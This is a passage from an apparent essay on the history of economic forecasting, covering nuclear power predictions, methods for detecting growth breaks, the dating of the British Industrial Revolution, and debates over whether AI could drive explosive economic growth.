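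Some in the nuclear industry later claimed that Strauss meant fusion, which is not yet a commercial source of power. But Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concludes in *Too Cheap to Meter* that Strauss probably meant ordinary fission reactors and was speaking only for himself. Strauss had told his audience that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions", then made several predictions. A former member of his agency recalled that nobody took the "too cheap to meter" remark very seriously.

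Official forecasts are a fairer test. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have about 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980. In 1967, after a rush of reactor orders, it raised its forecast to 120–170 gigawatts. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 gigawatts, much closer to the forecast made before the rush.

Forecasts for 2000 were further off. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by then, but there were 104. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast more than 3,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide, but the total was about 350.

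The rush of orders misled forecasters because the first prices did not reflect costs. General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen early plants at fixed prices to open the market, and lost heavily on them. Utilities then ordered reactors much larger than any in operation. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office reported that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their first estimates.

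Safety rules changed while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work, and each year of delay added interest. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced most of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision.

Electricity demand also fell short of forecasts. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, doubling every ten years, but the growth rate fell by more than half after 1973. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Orders had already collapsed when the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 further hurt the industry.

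Cheaper nuclear power might not have brought an industrial revolution either. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors by 2000, and no industrial revolution resulted. A reactor supplies the same electricity as a coal plant, so its customers had no reason to reorganise their work the way factory owners did when they put a motor in each machine. Even if the fuel had been free, households would still have paid for the power stations and the wires.

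### Repeated announcements of a new industrial revolution

Atomic energy was also one of many technologies that writers called a new industrial revolution. The sociologist Harry Elmer Barnes wrote in 1948 that it would bring a fourth industrial revolution. Two years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener, counting differently, used "second industrial revolution" for automatic control. In 1966 the National Commission listed "second industrial revolution" among the stock phrases of the day.

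Public figures have since announced the fourth industrial revolution again. Fleming (2021), in *Productivity Growth and Capital Deepening in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, credits Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, with drawing the most attention to the idea. Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England, said the revolution was "just beginning", while Joe Biden said in 2020 that the United States was in the middle of it.

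Fleming thinks these leaders were reacting to two decades of disappointing growth. Slow growth seems to encourage announcements of a revolution as well as fears about machines. Nobody keeps a complete list of such announcements, so we can't calculate how often they come true. But writers have made them about several technologies in every generation since the 1940s, far more often than growth has accelerated, so a new announcement is very weak evidence that a revolution is coming.

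### Scoring long-range forecasts

Scoring all of a forecaster's predictions is a fairer test than collecting famous failures or successes. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research did this for the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, at the request of Holden Karnofsky, who wanted to know whether long-range forecasts deserve any weight. Its researchers collected predictions from the writers' non-fiction and marked them right, wrong or ambiguous. Excluding the ambiguous predictions, Asimov and Clarke were right nearly half the time, and Heinlein was right about a far smaller share.

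Professional forecasters did about as well. Long-range forecasting became an organised activity in the 1960s. Daniel Bell, a sociologist who had served on the automation commission, wrote the opening essay of Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). That year Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations "very likely" before the end of the century. The list includes pocket phones, but also artificial moons to light large areas at night.

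*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that judges later rated fewer than half of the hundred items on Kahn and Wiener's list as having arrived on time. Kahn and Wiener had called all of them very likely, so they were badly overconfident.

Hit rates like these are hard to interpret. A forecaster can raise the rate by predicting easy things, and graders who know the outcome may read vague predictions generously. Asimov and Clarke may also be famous partly because some of their predictions came true, in which case their records would be better than the typical forecaster's. Most of the predictions came without probabilities, so nobody can check whether the writers were right more often when they were more confident. The rates also give a prediction about a gadget the same weight as one about the whole economy. And a forecaster can be right that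 a machine will exist but wrong about its effects, as the Triple Revolution committee was with computers.

Accuracy also varied widely between fields. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright suggests this was because computing had been getting steadily cheaper and more powerful for years, and the trend continued. That trend came from machines that customers had bought and used. Nuclear power seemed to be on a similar path in the mid-1960s, with larger plants and lower quoted prices, but its trend came largely from estimates for plants that nobody had finished building.

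## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Observers in the seven cases trusted bad evidence, or waited for measures that had not yet changed, more often than they overlooked good evidence. The table below lists the main signals, with two rows for cases that produced more than one kind of signal.

| Case | Signal | What observers took it to mean | What happened | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
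| Classical economists | Scarce farmland and, for Jevons, scarce coal | Growth would end | Growth sped up after 1830 | False |
| Classical economists | Mills, engines and factory towns | A local evil or a passing advantage | Lasting growth followed | Missed |
| British growth figures | Output per worker rising 0.3% a year, 1770–1820 | Nothing, because nobody had the figures | Growth reached 0.9% a year after 1830 | Delayed |
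| Earlier growth spurts | Fast growth in Holland, 1540s–1590s | Unknown, but it could have suggested lasting growth | Output per person levelled off | False for anyone who relied on it |
| Railway Mania | High share prices in 1845 | New lines would earn about 10% a year | Revenue came about a decade too late | False about profits |
| Railway Mania | Lardner's revenue calculation of 1846 | Most reviewers ignored it | The new lines earned far too little | Missed |
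| Electric power | Slow growth of US factory productivity before 1919 | Nothing, because the index came later | Productivity surged in the 1920s | Delayed |
| Computers | Slow US productivity growth before 1995 | Slow growth would continue | Growth surged | Delayed |
| Computers | Fast US productivity growth, 1995–2004 | Fast growth would continue | Growth fell by about half | False |
| Automation and nuclear power | High unemployment in the early 1960s | Machines were ending the need for workers | Employment grew by 17.5 million in ten years | False |
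| Automation and nuclear power | A rush of reactor orders in the 1960s | About 1,000 US reactors by 2000 | The country had 104 | False |

The table has six false signals, three delayed ones and only two missed ones, though a different choice of signals would change the counts. Many of the errors arose because observers expected the recent past to continue. The classical economists extrapolated from centuries of evidence, and the Triple Revolution committee from three years.

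The cases differ most in how much data observers had. Nobody in 1800 could look up national output. Forecasters in 2004 had decades of quarterly figures, but they missed a turning point too, so better statistics did not prevent this kind of error.

### Which kinds of evidence did best

Expert theories failed when experts assumed that something would stay fixed and new technology was about to change it, such as the importance of land or the fuel that a growing economy needs. Lardner's calculation of railway revenue and the National Commission's calculation of output per hour did much better. Both checked whether a popular expectation was consistent with other known quantities, without trying to predict the technology.

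National output responded late in all three industrial revolutions, and it gave false signals in Holland and in the United States in 2004. Prices and factor shares had a mixed record. Flat land rents before 1800 were perhaps the earliest sign that Britain was escaping its old limits, but rents then rose for thirty years. Wages sometimes overstated progress and at other times failed to reflect it.

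Investment booms showed what investors expected, but not whether they were right. There was demand in Britain for more railways after 1845, but American utilities ordered far more reactors than they finished.

Technical change within particular industries was the best early signal. In four cases it was visible before national productivity responded. British steam capacity and railway revenue were growing, American workshops were reporting gains from electric drive, and computers were becoming cheaper and more powerful. All of this evidence came from machines in use, unlike the quoted prices that misled forecasters of nuclear power. There is at least one clear exception, since Song China's iron industry also grew fast and no industrial revolution followed. Four successes and one failure are weak evidence for a general rule, and changes within industries were also a poor guide to when the wider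 effects would come.

### How long a rise in growth takes to detect

Growth varies from year to year with harvests, wars and recessions, so a forecaster needs several years of figures to tell a lasting rise from a chance run of good years. A short calculation gives the number of years this takes.

Suppose the forecaster knows the old average growth rate exactly. Growth then rises by d percentage points, and the yearly figures scatter around the new average with a standard deviation of s. The average of n years has a standard error of s/√n. Under the usual 5% test, the forecaster announces a change when the new average differs from the old one by more than 1.96 × s/√n. If the true rise d is exactly that large, the measured average is as likely to land above the threshold as below it. The wait for an even chance of detection is therefore

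n = (1.96 × s / d)²

The table assumes that s is 1.5 points. For an 80% chance of detection, 2.8 replaces 1.96.

| Rise in growth (points a year) | Years for an even chance | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 71 |
| 1 | 9 | 18 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

A rise in productivity growth that is half as large takes four times as long to confirm. US productivity growth rose by about 1.2 percentage points after 1995, so even a forecaster with perfect figures would have had to wait until about 2001 for an even chance of confirming the rise, and by then the surge had only a few years left.

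The formula also assumes that each year's growth is independent of the year before, that the forecaster knows when the change began, and that the figures are right. A simulation based on Canadian data suggests that the formula works well when the last two assumptions hold. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, generated thousands of artificial series resembling Canadian output per worker, added a rise in growth at a known date, and counted how often a statistical test detected it. Canadian growth had become unusually steady by then, with a yearly standard deviation of about 0.85 percentage points if quarters are independent. In the simulation, the test took about five years to have an even chance of detecting a rise of 0.7 points, and the formula gives 5.7 years. For a rise of 1.4 points, both give about six quarters.

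In practice the forecaster doesn't know when the change began and has to test many possible dates. Testing more dates makes a false break more likely, especially near the end of the series, where few years follow the supposed change. Economists therefore usually exclude dates in the first and last 15% of the observations. With fifty years of data, this rules out the latest seven and a half years, which matter most to a forecaster. When van Norden excluded only 5% at each end, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 8.6% of the time.

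Data revisions make breaks even harder to detect. Van Norden also ran a test designed to detect recent breaks on Canadian figures as first published. The test found strong evidence of a change in early 1999, but that evidence disappeared entirely when statisticians revised GDP in May 2002. Most of the apparent breaks came during recessions, when a temporary fall in productivity is easy to mistake for a lasting one.

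Corrected figures would remove only part of the uncertainty. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) finds that growth in later years changes estimates of the US productivity trend more than corrections to old data do. In its example, the Congressional Budget Office first estimated the underlying growth of total factor productivity at 1.2% for both 2008 and 2010. In 2021, it revised the estimate for 2008 to below zero and the one for 2010 to about 3%. Official estimates of actual productivity growth in 2010 had hardly changed, but the budget office had changed its view of how much of that growth was a temporary effect of the business cycle.

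Forecasters can try to shorten the wait by watching several series at once. *Tracking productivity in real time* adds other variables to the productivity figures and reports detecting changes in the trend within a year or two. But a model of this kind, by the economists James Kahn and Robert Rich, later gave unstable readings. In September 2006 it gave a probability well under 10% that the United States had been in a slow-growth period in the first quarter of that year. By December 2008 the probability for the same quarter was over 95%, and fifteen months later it was below 60%, according to van Norden.

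Forecasters who change their minds slowly are therefore not always careless. Edge and Laubach, in *Learning and Shifts in Trend Growth*, find that economists' long-run growth forecasts follow a simple rule that adjusts them gradually as new figures arrive. A forecaster who reacted faster would have detected the surge of 1995 sooner, but would also have announced more surges that never came.

### Dating the break in British growth

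Economists disagree about when British growth changed, even with two centuries of later data. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) fitted trend lines to the output estimates of Broadberry and his co-authors, extended to 1913. In *Localized or Generalized Growth?*, Pereira (2010) tested individual industries with a method that searches each series for its single most likely break. The table gives the main break each found around the Industrial Revolution, and two other estimates.

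| Measure | Source | Break | Growth before (% a year) | Growth after (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | Crafts and Mills | 1822 | 0.27 | 1.03 |
| GDP per person | A 2013 study that Crafts and Mills cite | 1853 | – | – |
| Total GDP | Crafts and Mills | 1781 | 0.60 | 2.04 |
| Industrial output | Crafts and Mills | 1781 | 0.67 | 2.66 |
| Total factor productivity | Bouscasse and colleagues | 1810 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
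| Woollen cloth | Pereira | 1773 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Paper | Pereira | 1777 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Cotton yarn | Pereira | 1781 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| Iron | Pereira | 1790 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| Sugar | Pereira | 1797 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Coal | Pereira | None before 1800 | – | – |

The dates for the national measures alone span more than seventy years. Part of the spread is real, because population growth kept the rise in total output from showing up in output per person until the 1820s. The rest comes from choices of method. The 2013 study allowed exactly two breaks and used data up to 2011, which put the breaks in 1582 and 1853. Bouscasse and colleagues assumed the 1810 break and estimated only the earlier one, around 1600.

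Crafts and Mills chose their breaks in GDP per person by eye, guided by Broadberry's account. They then calculated narrow margins of error, such as 0.97–1.09% a year for growth after 1822, by treating the break dates as known and the trend between them as a straight line, which understates the uncertainty. When they fitted a smooth trend that could bend at any time, no difference between periods was statistically significant at the usual level, and the standard margin of error for trend growth included zero even after the Industrial Revolution. They reject the implication that a Victorian forecaster could not have ruled out a return to stagnation, and prefer the straight-line model because it fits the data well, but a Victorian forecaster would not have known the break dates that model needs.

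Other economists have looked for a change in how the economy responded to shocks. Greasley and Oxley (1994), in *Structural change and unit root testing*, date the Industrial Revolution to 1780–1851 because shocks to industrial output seemed to have permanent effects in those years, while at other times output returned to its trend. Crafts and Mills find that the difference disappears if the trend is a curve instead of a straight line. The result therefore depends on the shape of trend the economist assumes.

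Pereira's results support the view that individual industries gave an earlier signal than GDP per person. Growth rose in eleven of the fifteen industries with results for 1750–1800, and many of those eleven were outside cotton and iron. Most of these breaks came thirty to fifty years before the one Crafts and Mills find in GDP per person.

However, an observer could not have confirmed a break in the year it happened, and output varies much more in a single industry than it does nationally. If cotton yarn output growth had a yearly standard deviation of 10 points, then by the detection formula it would have taken about seventeen years, until 1798, to confirm the 4.8-point rise in that growth. That is still decades before national output per person responded.

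The late breaks are less convincing. Pereira excluded only 1% of the years at each end, so the sugar break of 1797 rests on three years of later data, and van Norden's simulations show that a related test gives too many false positives near the end of a series. Even a genuine break would not show that an industry transformed the economy. Sugar's growth after the break was slightly faster than iron's, but nobody believes that sugar refining transformed the British economy. Coal, which Wrigley considers decisive, shows no break before 1800 because its use had been growing for centuries.

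### How false alarms change the picture

A signal can look more reliable than it is to a historian who studies only successes. Suppose inventors develop 20 promising technologies over two centuries, and 3 of them transform the economy. An early signal, such as rapidly rising sales, appears in all 3 and in 8 of the other 17.

| | Transformed the economy | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal appeared | 3 | 8 | 11 |
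| No signal | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 3 | 17 | 20 |

The signal appeared in 11 cases, including all 3 successes. A forecaster who predicted a transformation each time it appeared would have been right 27% of the time. That is better than the 15% chance for a technology picked at random, but a transformation is still unlikely. A historian who studies only the successes may overrate the signal because it appears in all of them.

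In this example, the signal is more useful when it is absent, because none of the 9 technologies without it succeeded. But three successes are too few to establish this. A signal that came before only 60% of transformations would appear before all three successes about a fifth of the time (0.6³ = 0.22).

Forgotten failures make the signal look more reliable than it is. If there were another 20 failed technologies that nobody wrote about, and the signal appeared in the same proportion of them, the forecaster would be right only about one time in seven.

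Filling in this grid with real technologies would require a list made before anyone knew which would succeed. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of a hundred innovations is one possible starting point, because it includes failures that a later historian would probably have left out. Someone would still have to find out which of the innovations had rising sales, falling costs or heavy investment at the time. The list is also an imperfect fit because few of them were meant to transform a whole economy.

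## Whether the British acceleration is a precedent for AI

Some forecasters argue that because growth once rose about tenfold, it could do so again. Davidson (2021) gives the usual figures in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* In his data, growth in total world output first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Another tenfold rise would take it to 30% a year, his threshold for explosive growth.

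Britain's acceleration was smaller, about fourfold for output per person by Crafts and Mills's figures. The world figures cover a longer period and include population growth. That makes them the better comparison if AI systems come to work like additional people, but a poor guide to how fast incomes rose during the Industrial Revolution.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes two million years of growth in world output as three modes: hunting, farming and industry. Output doubles at a steady pace within each mode, and each new mode grows about a hundred times faster than the one before. The shift to farming was abrupt because farming largely replaced hunting, while the Industrial Revolution was smoother because industry and farming complemented each other.

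In the 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson estimates that world output was doubling about every 15 years, some sixty times faster than under farming, which implies a doubling time of about 900 years for farming. He estimates that the population of hunters doubled about every 225,000 years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 225,000 years | – |
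| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry, 20th century | About 15 years | About 60 times |
| Industry, once fully established | About 6 years | About 150 times |

Hanson predicts the next mode by assuming a similar speed-up. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives a doubling time of three months, and dividing 6 years by 150 gives two weeks. His estimates range from days to weeks in different versions of the paper. His blog post *Testing My Growth Model* predicts that within a century or so the economy will switch to doubling every month or faster, and that the switch will take no more than five years. Each earlier mode multiplied world output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings, which would take 120 years at 15 years each.

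An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so Hanson's precedent implies far more than 30% growth. But he extrapolates from only two changes of mode, and claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" another. His prediction that industry was slowly approaching a doubling time of six years, or about 12% growth a year, has also done badly so far. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, which uses estimates compiled by the economist Brad DeLong, world output took 15 years to double in the period ending in 1975, 20 years in the period ending in 1995, and more than 20 years after that.

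### Roodman's accelerating curve

The main alternative to separate modes is a single long acceleration. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fits a curve in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. His reasoning, in the article on Open Philanthropy's website, is that a larger world economy has more capacity to innovate. (Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that also published Davidson's report, is now called Coefficient Giving.) Leaving out random shocks, the simplest form of such a curve is

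growth rate = a × Y^B

where Y is world output and a and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is positive, every increase in output raises the growth rate, and output reaches infinity at a finite date T. Solving the equation gives the growth rate at any earlier date t:

growth rate = 1 ÷ (B × (T − t))

The table below uses T = 2047 and B = 0.5, chosen because it roughly fits Davidson's first two dates.

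| Date | Growth on the curve (% a year) | Growth in Davidson's data (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1400 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shortly after 1900 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 2019 | 7 | About 3 |

The curve is too low for the early twentieth century and too high for today. Roodman's full model allows for random shocks, so it predicts a range of outcomes. He fitted it only to data from before each period to check how unusual that period was. The model fit poorly for the nineteenth-century surge and the steady growth of recent decades. Roodman (2020) gives a probability of about 0.1 for a departure as large as the nineteenth-century surge in either direction. This is not strong evidence against the model, but growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the earlier trend predicted.

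AI Impacts finds the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend when it plots doubling times against the size of the world economy, though it calls this analysis "very crude".

Given the size of the economy in 2019, Roodman's model predicts that output will almost certainly become infinite, with a median date of 2047. He calls this implausible but does not think it refutes the approach. When he adds the depletion of natural resources to the model, output no longer becomes infinite, and an explosion can lead to a collapse. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run and that the range of credible futures is wide, which is much weaker support for explosive growth than the 2047 date suggests.

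### How Davidson uses the long record

Davidson uses an idea-based theory of growth to explain both the acceleration and the later steady growth. Before about 1880, new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, which broke this feedback loop. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown by about 2% a year. If AI systems could replace researchers and other workers, higher output would pay for more AI systems, and the loop would start again.

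For the near future, he gives more weight to the steady growth of the last 150 years, because those data are better. He gives the older acceleration more weight the further ahead he forecasts, so he is not simply extending Roodman's curve. He also argues that since growth has risen greatly before and nobody fully understands why, it would be strange to rule out another rise. This argument holds whether growth rose in Hanson's steps or along Roodman's curve.

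Economists in the survey Davidson cites forecast growth far below 30%. On average, they expected world output per person to grow 2.1% a year up to 2100, and all of them thought this rate was at least 90% likely to stay below 5%. But the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900–2000 and included no questions about advanced AI. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also considers stagnation highly plausible, because new ideas seem to require ever more researchers and population growth is slowing.

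### Garfinkel's objection to the early data

The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that a long acceleration preceded the Industrial Revolution. His 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the world economy for thousands of years. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000–400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The best archaeological data are slightly hard to reconcile with the claim.

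Errors in early population figures can substantially change estimates of early growth. If the true world population in AD 1 was 1.5 times the standard estimate, average growth over the next 1,500 years was about 0.027 percentage points a year lower than the standard estimate implies. That difference is almost as large as the 0.03% growth rate at which Davidson's first tenfold rise begins.

Garfinkel accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. He also finds that Kremer's model may stop predicting acceleration if one of its main parameters is estimated from more recent data. On his view, we have less reason to expect another explosion of growth, though even a single past transition shows that such an explosion is possible.

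In a reply to Garfinkel's essay, a commenter accepts that the figures for AD 1 are too poor to use but still prefers continuous acceleration. Dropping those figures removes evidence against continuous acceleration as well as for it, because growth between AD 1 and 1500 also fits Roodman's curve badly. The commenter argues that the data improve after 1500 and show growth rising continuously instead of jumping once. A model with separate modes also has a growth rate to adjust for each mode and a date for each change, so these extra parameters alone should make it fit better.

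The population of Great Britain and Ireland grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820, according to the Maddison Project, a database of historical output and population. These figures seem to support the commenter, but much of the apparent acceleration before 1700 was England's recovery from the Black Death, which took until about 1630. Garfinkel's case against the older data is stronger than his case for a single transition, because the dispute over when British growth began shows how hard it is to tell a jump from a gradual rise, even with good records.

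### Jones's objection to ratios

Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, objects to measuring the rise in growth as a ratio, because the ratio depends heavily on the starting rate. Growth went from 0.3% to 3%, a tenfold rise, but the rise would be thirtyfold from 0.1% and a hundredfold from 0.03%. From zero it would be infinite, and any growth rate would then seem to have a precedent. In percentage points, the rise is about 3 in every case. Jones therefore thinks history shows that growth can rise by about 3 points, and that nothing like a 30-point rise has ever happened.

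He also points out that if income per person grew 30% a year, it would double about every two and a half years and multiply roughly a thousandfold in a little over 25 years. US income per person is now about a hundred times the minimum needed to avoid starvation, so people would have to make ten times the gains of all human history in one generation.

Davidson agrees that the ratio is sensitive to the starting growth rate and says he now relies on it less. But he asks Jones to imagine two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could reach 3%. One notes that growth has risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so another tenfold rise is possible. The other replies that history shows a rise of only about 0.3 points, and that 3% growth would require centuries of technical progress in a single decade. The first economist would have been right. To exclude arbitrarily low starting rates, Davidson suggests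 using only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of output.

Davidson's example is a weaker test than it looks. Each step in his series is tenfold because he chose to date when growth passed 0.03%, 0.3% and 3%. Only the time between these thresholds comes from the data. The example does show that an economist in 1600 would have been wrong to dismiss 3% growth for lack of precedent.

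British output per person offers another test. On van Zanden and Bolt's figures, its trend growth was 0.02% a year in 1353–1663 and 0.32% in 1708–1822, leaving out the short spurt in between. Someone who knew these rates in 1822 and expected growth to rise again by the same ratio would have forecast 5.1% a year. Someone who expected it to rise again by the same number of percentage points would have forecast 0.62%. Crafts and Mills estimate that growth after 1822 was 1.03%. Adding percentage points came closer here, but the forecast was still 40% too low.

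### Clancy's measure of the British rise

The economist Matt Clancy proposes a different way to apply the British experience to the present. Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*, had already debated whether AI would cause a sharp break in growth. In July 2026 Clancy estimated how large a comparable break would be today. His calculation has four steps:

1. British growth rose from 0.07% to 1.02% a year, or by 0.95 percentage points.
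2. He compares this rise with how much British growth normally varied from year to year. A rise of one point is large in a steady economy but small in one where a bad harvest can cut output by several per cent.
3. He finds the rise that would be equally large relative to the yearly variation in today's leading economies.
4. He adds that rise to their current growth and gets about 2.8% a year.

As a formula, with variation measured by the standard deviation:

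new growth = current growth + 0.95 × (variation today ÷ variation in Britain then)

The table applies three methods to the same British figures, and the results differ greatly. The first two methods start from growth of 2% a year, Davidson's figure for the leading economies since 1900.

| What stays the same as in Britain | Growth after another such rise (% a year) |
|---|---|
| Ratio of new growth to old | 29 |
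| Rise in percentage points | 2.95 |
| Rise relative to yearly variation (Clancy) | About 2.8 |

Clancy's method avoids the problem that Jones identified because it measures the acceleration in percentage points instead of as a ratio. If the old British growth rate was 0.02% instead of 0.07%, the ratio of new to old growth rises from about 15 to 51, but the difference grows only from 0.95 to 1.00 percentage points. The 2.8% growth that Clancy arrives at would transform living standards over a century, as British growth did, but few people would call it explosive.

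The best reply is that yearly variation has little to do with how far long-run growth can rise. Britain's output once varied because of harvests and wars. If a central bank halved today's variation, Clancy's formula would halve the expected rise in growth, even though nothing about AI had changed. Comparing a rise with the usual variation is the right way to work out how long economists would need to detect it, as in the detection formula described earlier, but it can't show how large the rise will be unless whatever causes the yearly variation also limits long-run growth.

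None of the three methods uses information about AI. A forecaster choosing between 3% and 29% has to ask what caused the British rise and whether AI could have the same effect.

### From scarce land to scarce labour

Bouscasse and colleagues found that land became much less important to British production after 1760. In a piece published online in 2026 on whether the British acceleration is a precedent for AI, one writer argues that this change alone could have produced the acceleration, even without other gains in productivity.

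In this account, towns and workshops grew between 1600 and 1800, but scarce land limited economic growth. Around 1800, steam engines burning coal let producers do without much of that land, and growth accelerated. The years since 1970 resemble the period from 1600 to 1800, because software and other information industries have grown but the economy still depends on human labour, whose supply rises slowly. If AI could replace labour as coal replaced land, growth could accelerate again.

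Two things would have to be true for this to happen:

- The AI sector, meaning everything AI systems do directly, including through robots, would have to produce a large majority of the economy's value added.
- The AI sector and its whole supply chain would have to need very little human labour.

A firm can employ few people and still depend heavily on labour through its supply chain. Suppose an AI company spends 10 cents of each dollar of revenue on its own staff and the rest on chips, buildings and electricity. If 40% of what it pays its suppliers ends up as wages somewhere along the chain, labour receives another 36 cents. The labour share of the service is then 46%, not 10%. Calculating the real figure would require tracing wages through software, chip design and manufacture, chipmaking equipment, data-centre construction and power generation.

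The author knows of no serious estimate of this share or of how it is changing, and therefore considers current data uninformative about how close a takeoff is. AI revenue is growing fast, but the sector is still small, and its growth today is very weak evidence of how fast it could grow once it is ten times larger. Labour's share of national income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s. This is evidence against AI already replacing labour on a large scale, but a large change in a small sector might not show up in an economy-wide average.

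The comparison is more useful than one based on a ratio of growth rates, because it identifies something to measure. But it oversimplifies the history, since land's share of British income was already falling before steam engines supplied much power. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that European cities near coalfields grew faster after 1750, which is evidence that coal mattered, but not necessarily that steam engines did.

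The effect on growth was also modest. As British production became less dependent on land, growth in output per person rose to about 1% a year, far below the 30% discussed in the AI debate. Labour was still scarce, and a population cannot double in a few years. The author acknowledges that labour is harder to replace than farmland because people do so many different kinds of work. Even if AI could replace labour, natural resources might then limit growth. But firms could build AI systems much faster than families can raise workers, so growth could exceed the British rate if nothing else limited it.

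### Predictions that need no historical precedent

Models of automated labour reach their results from assumptions about production, so they do not need a past acceleration to be valid. In an ordinary growth model, adding machines without adding workers soon brings diminishing returns. If machines can do every job that people do, this limit disappears, and output is simply proportional to the stock of machines:

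Y = A × K

where K is the value of all machines, including AI systems, and A is the annual output from a dollar's worth of them. If people invest a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, then with A constant

growth of output = s × A − d

Suppose people invest 25% of output, a dollar of machines produces 33 cents of output a year, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. Output then grows by about 3.3% a year (0.25 × 33% − 5%). For output to grow by 30% a year, a dollar of machines would have to produce $1.40, about four times as much (0.25 × 140% − 5%). So replacing all workers with machines is not enough for explosive growth at this rate of investment. The machines must also be very productive for their cost, or people must invest a much larger share of output.

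In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) identify three ways that AI could raise growth about tenfold. First, AI workers can multiply as output grows, and more workers and more ideas together raise output more than proportionally. Second, the AI workforce can expand very quickly. Third, automating many jobs quickly would itself cause a large jump in output. They compare the possible acceleration to the Industrial Revolution, but none of these mechanisms depends on the comparison. They also assess nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI behave as intended, and slow automation.

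Jones considers bottlenecks the most serious obstacle. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year, but economic growth has not accelerated. As computing gets cheaper, its share of spending falls and the share of slow-changing activities rises. Farming once produced about half of US output and now produces a couple of per cent, even though one combine harvester in Illinois gathered 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018. Self-driving cars would save drivers' time but would not get passengers across town any faster.

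The steps that AI can't do limit how much it can raise output. If a job consists of two steps that each take an hour, and AI does one of them instantly, output per hour doubles but can go no higher. To multiply output a thousandfold in this way, AI would have to take over all but a thousandth of the original work. People can often change what they make or avoid the slow step, so real limits are looser.

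Davidson thinks there is room for very large gains before such limits bind. Average world output is about $10,000 per person a year, and some people already spend more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would require a hundredfold increase, or about 18 years of 30% growth. He argues that much of it could come from AI experts in medicine, teaching, law and entertainment, without new kinds of infrastructure. His example shows that growth on this scale would not require unimaginable products. Bottlenecks could still limit it, though, because many of the things these people buy, such as houses in good locations and other people's time, are hard to multiply.

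Research may have bottlenecks of its own. *The Economist*'s *Eureka all day long* explains that some theories predict growth will rise without limit if new ideas lead to further ideas quickly enough. Human researchers have never reached that point, and some economists think ideas are getting harder to find. AI researchers might reach it by working in far greater numbers, but Jones expects they would still need to run experiments, some of which take years.

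The historical argument could be wrong even if the models are right, and vice versa. If Garfinkel is right, Davidson loses much of his evidence that a feedback loop between ideas and population drove growth for thousands of years. But he also uses many models that economists designed to explain the steady growth of the last century, and these too usually predict explosive growth once he assumes that machines can replace workers. If machines cannot replace workers in enough tasks, those predictions fail even if world growth did rise tenfold after 1400.

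Forecasts based on such assumptions need not reach 30% annual growth either. *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) describes an internal model at the AI developer Anthropic that assumes the technology keeps improving. In that model, US output could rise under certain conditions from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. That would be growth of about 10% a year, more than three times Clancy's figure but a third of Davidson's threshold. As of July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had found no decisive evidence of an economic transformation.

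## Whether AI will repeat earlier delays

Even if AI can raise growth sharply, the gains may take decades to appear in productivity figures. With steam, this took about 80 years after Watt's engine, and with electric power, about 40 years after the first power stations. But Crafts, who compared these delays most closely, thought the effect of computers had appeared "quite fast".

### Steam, electricity and computers compared

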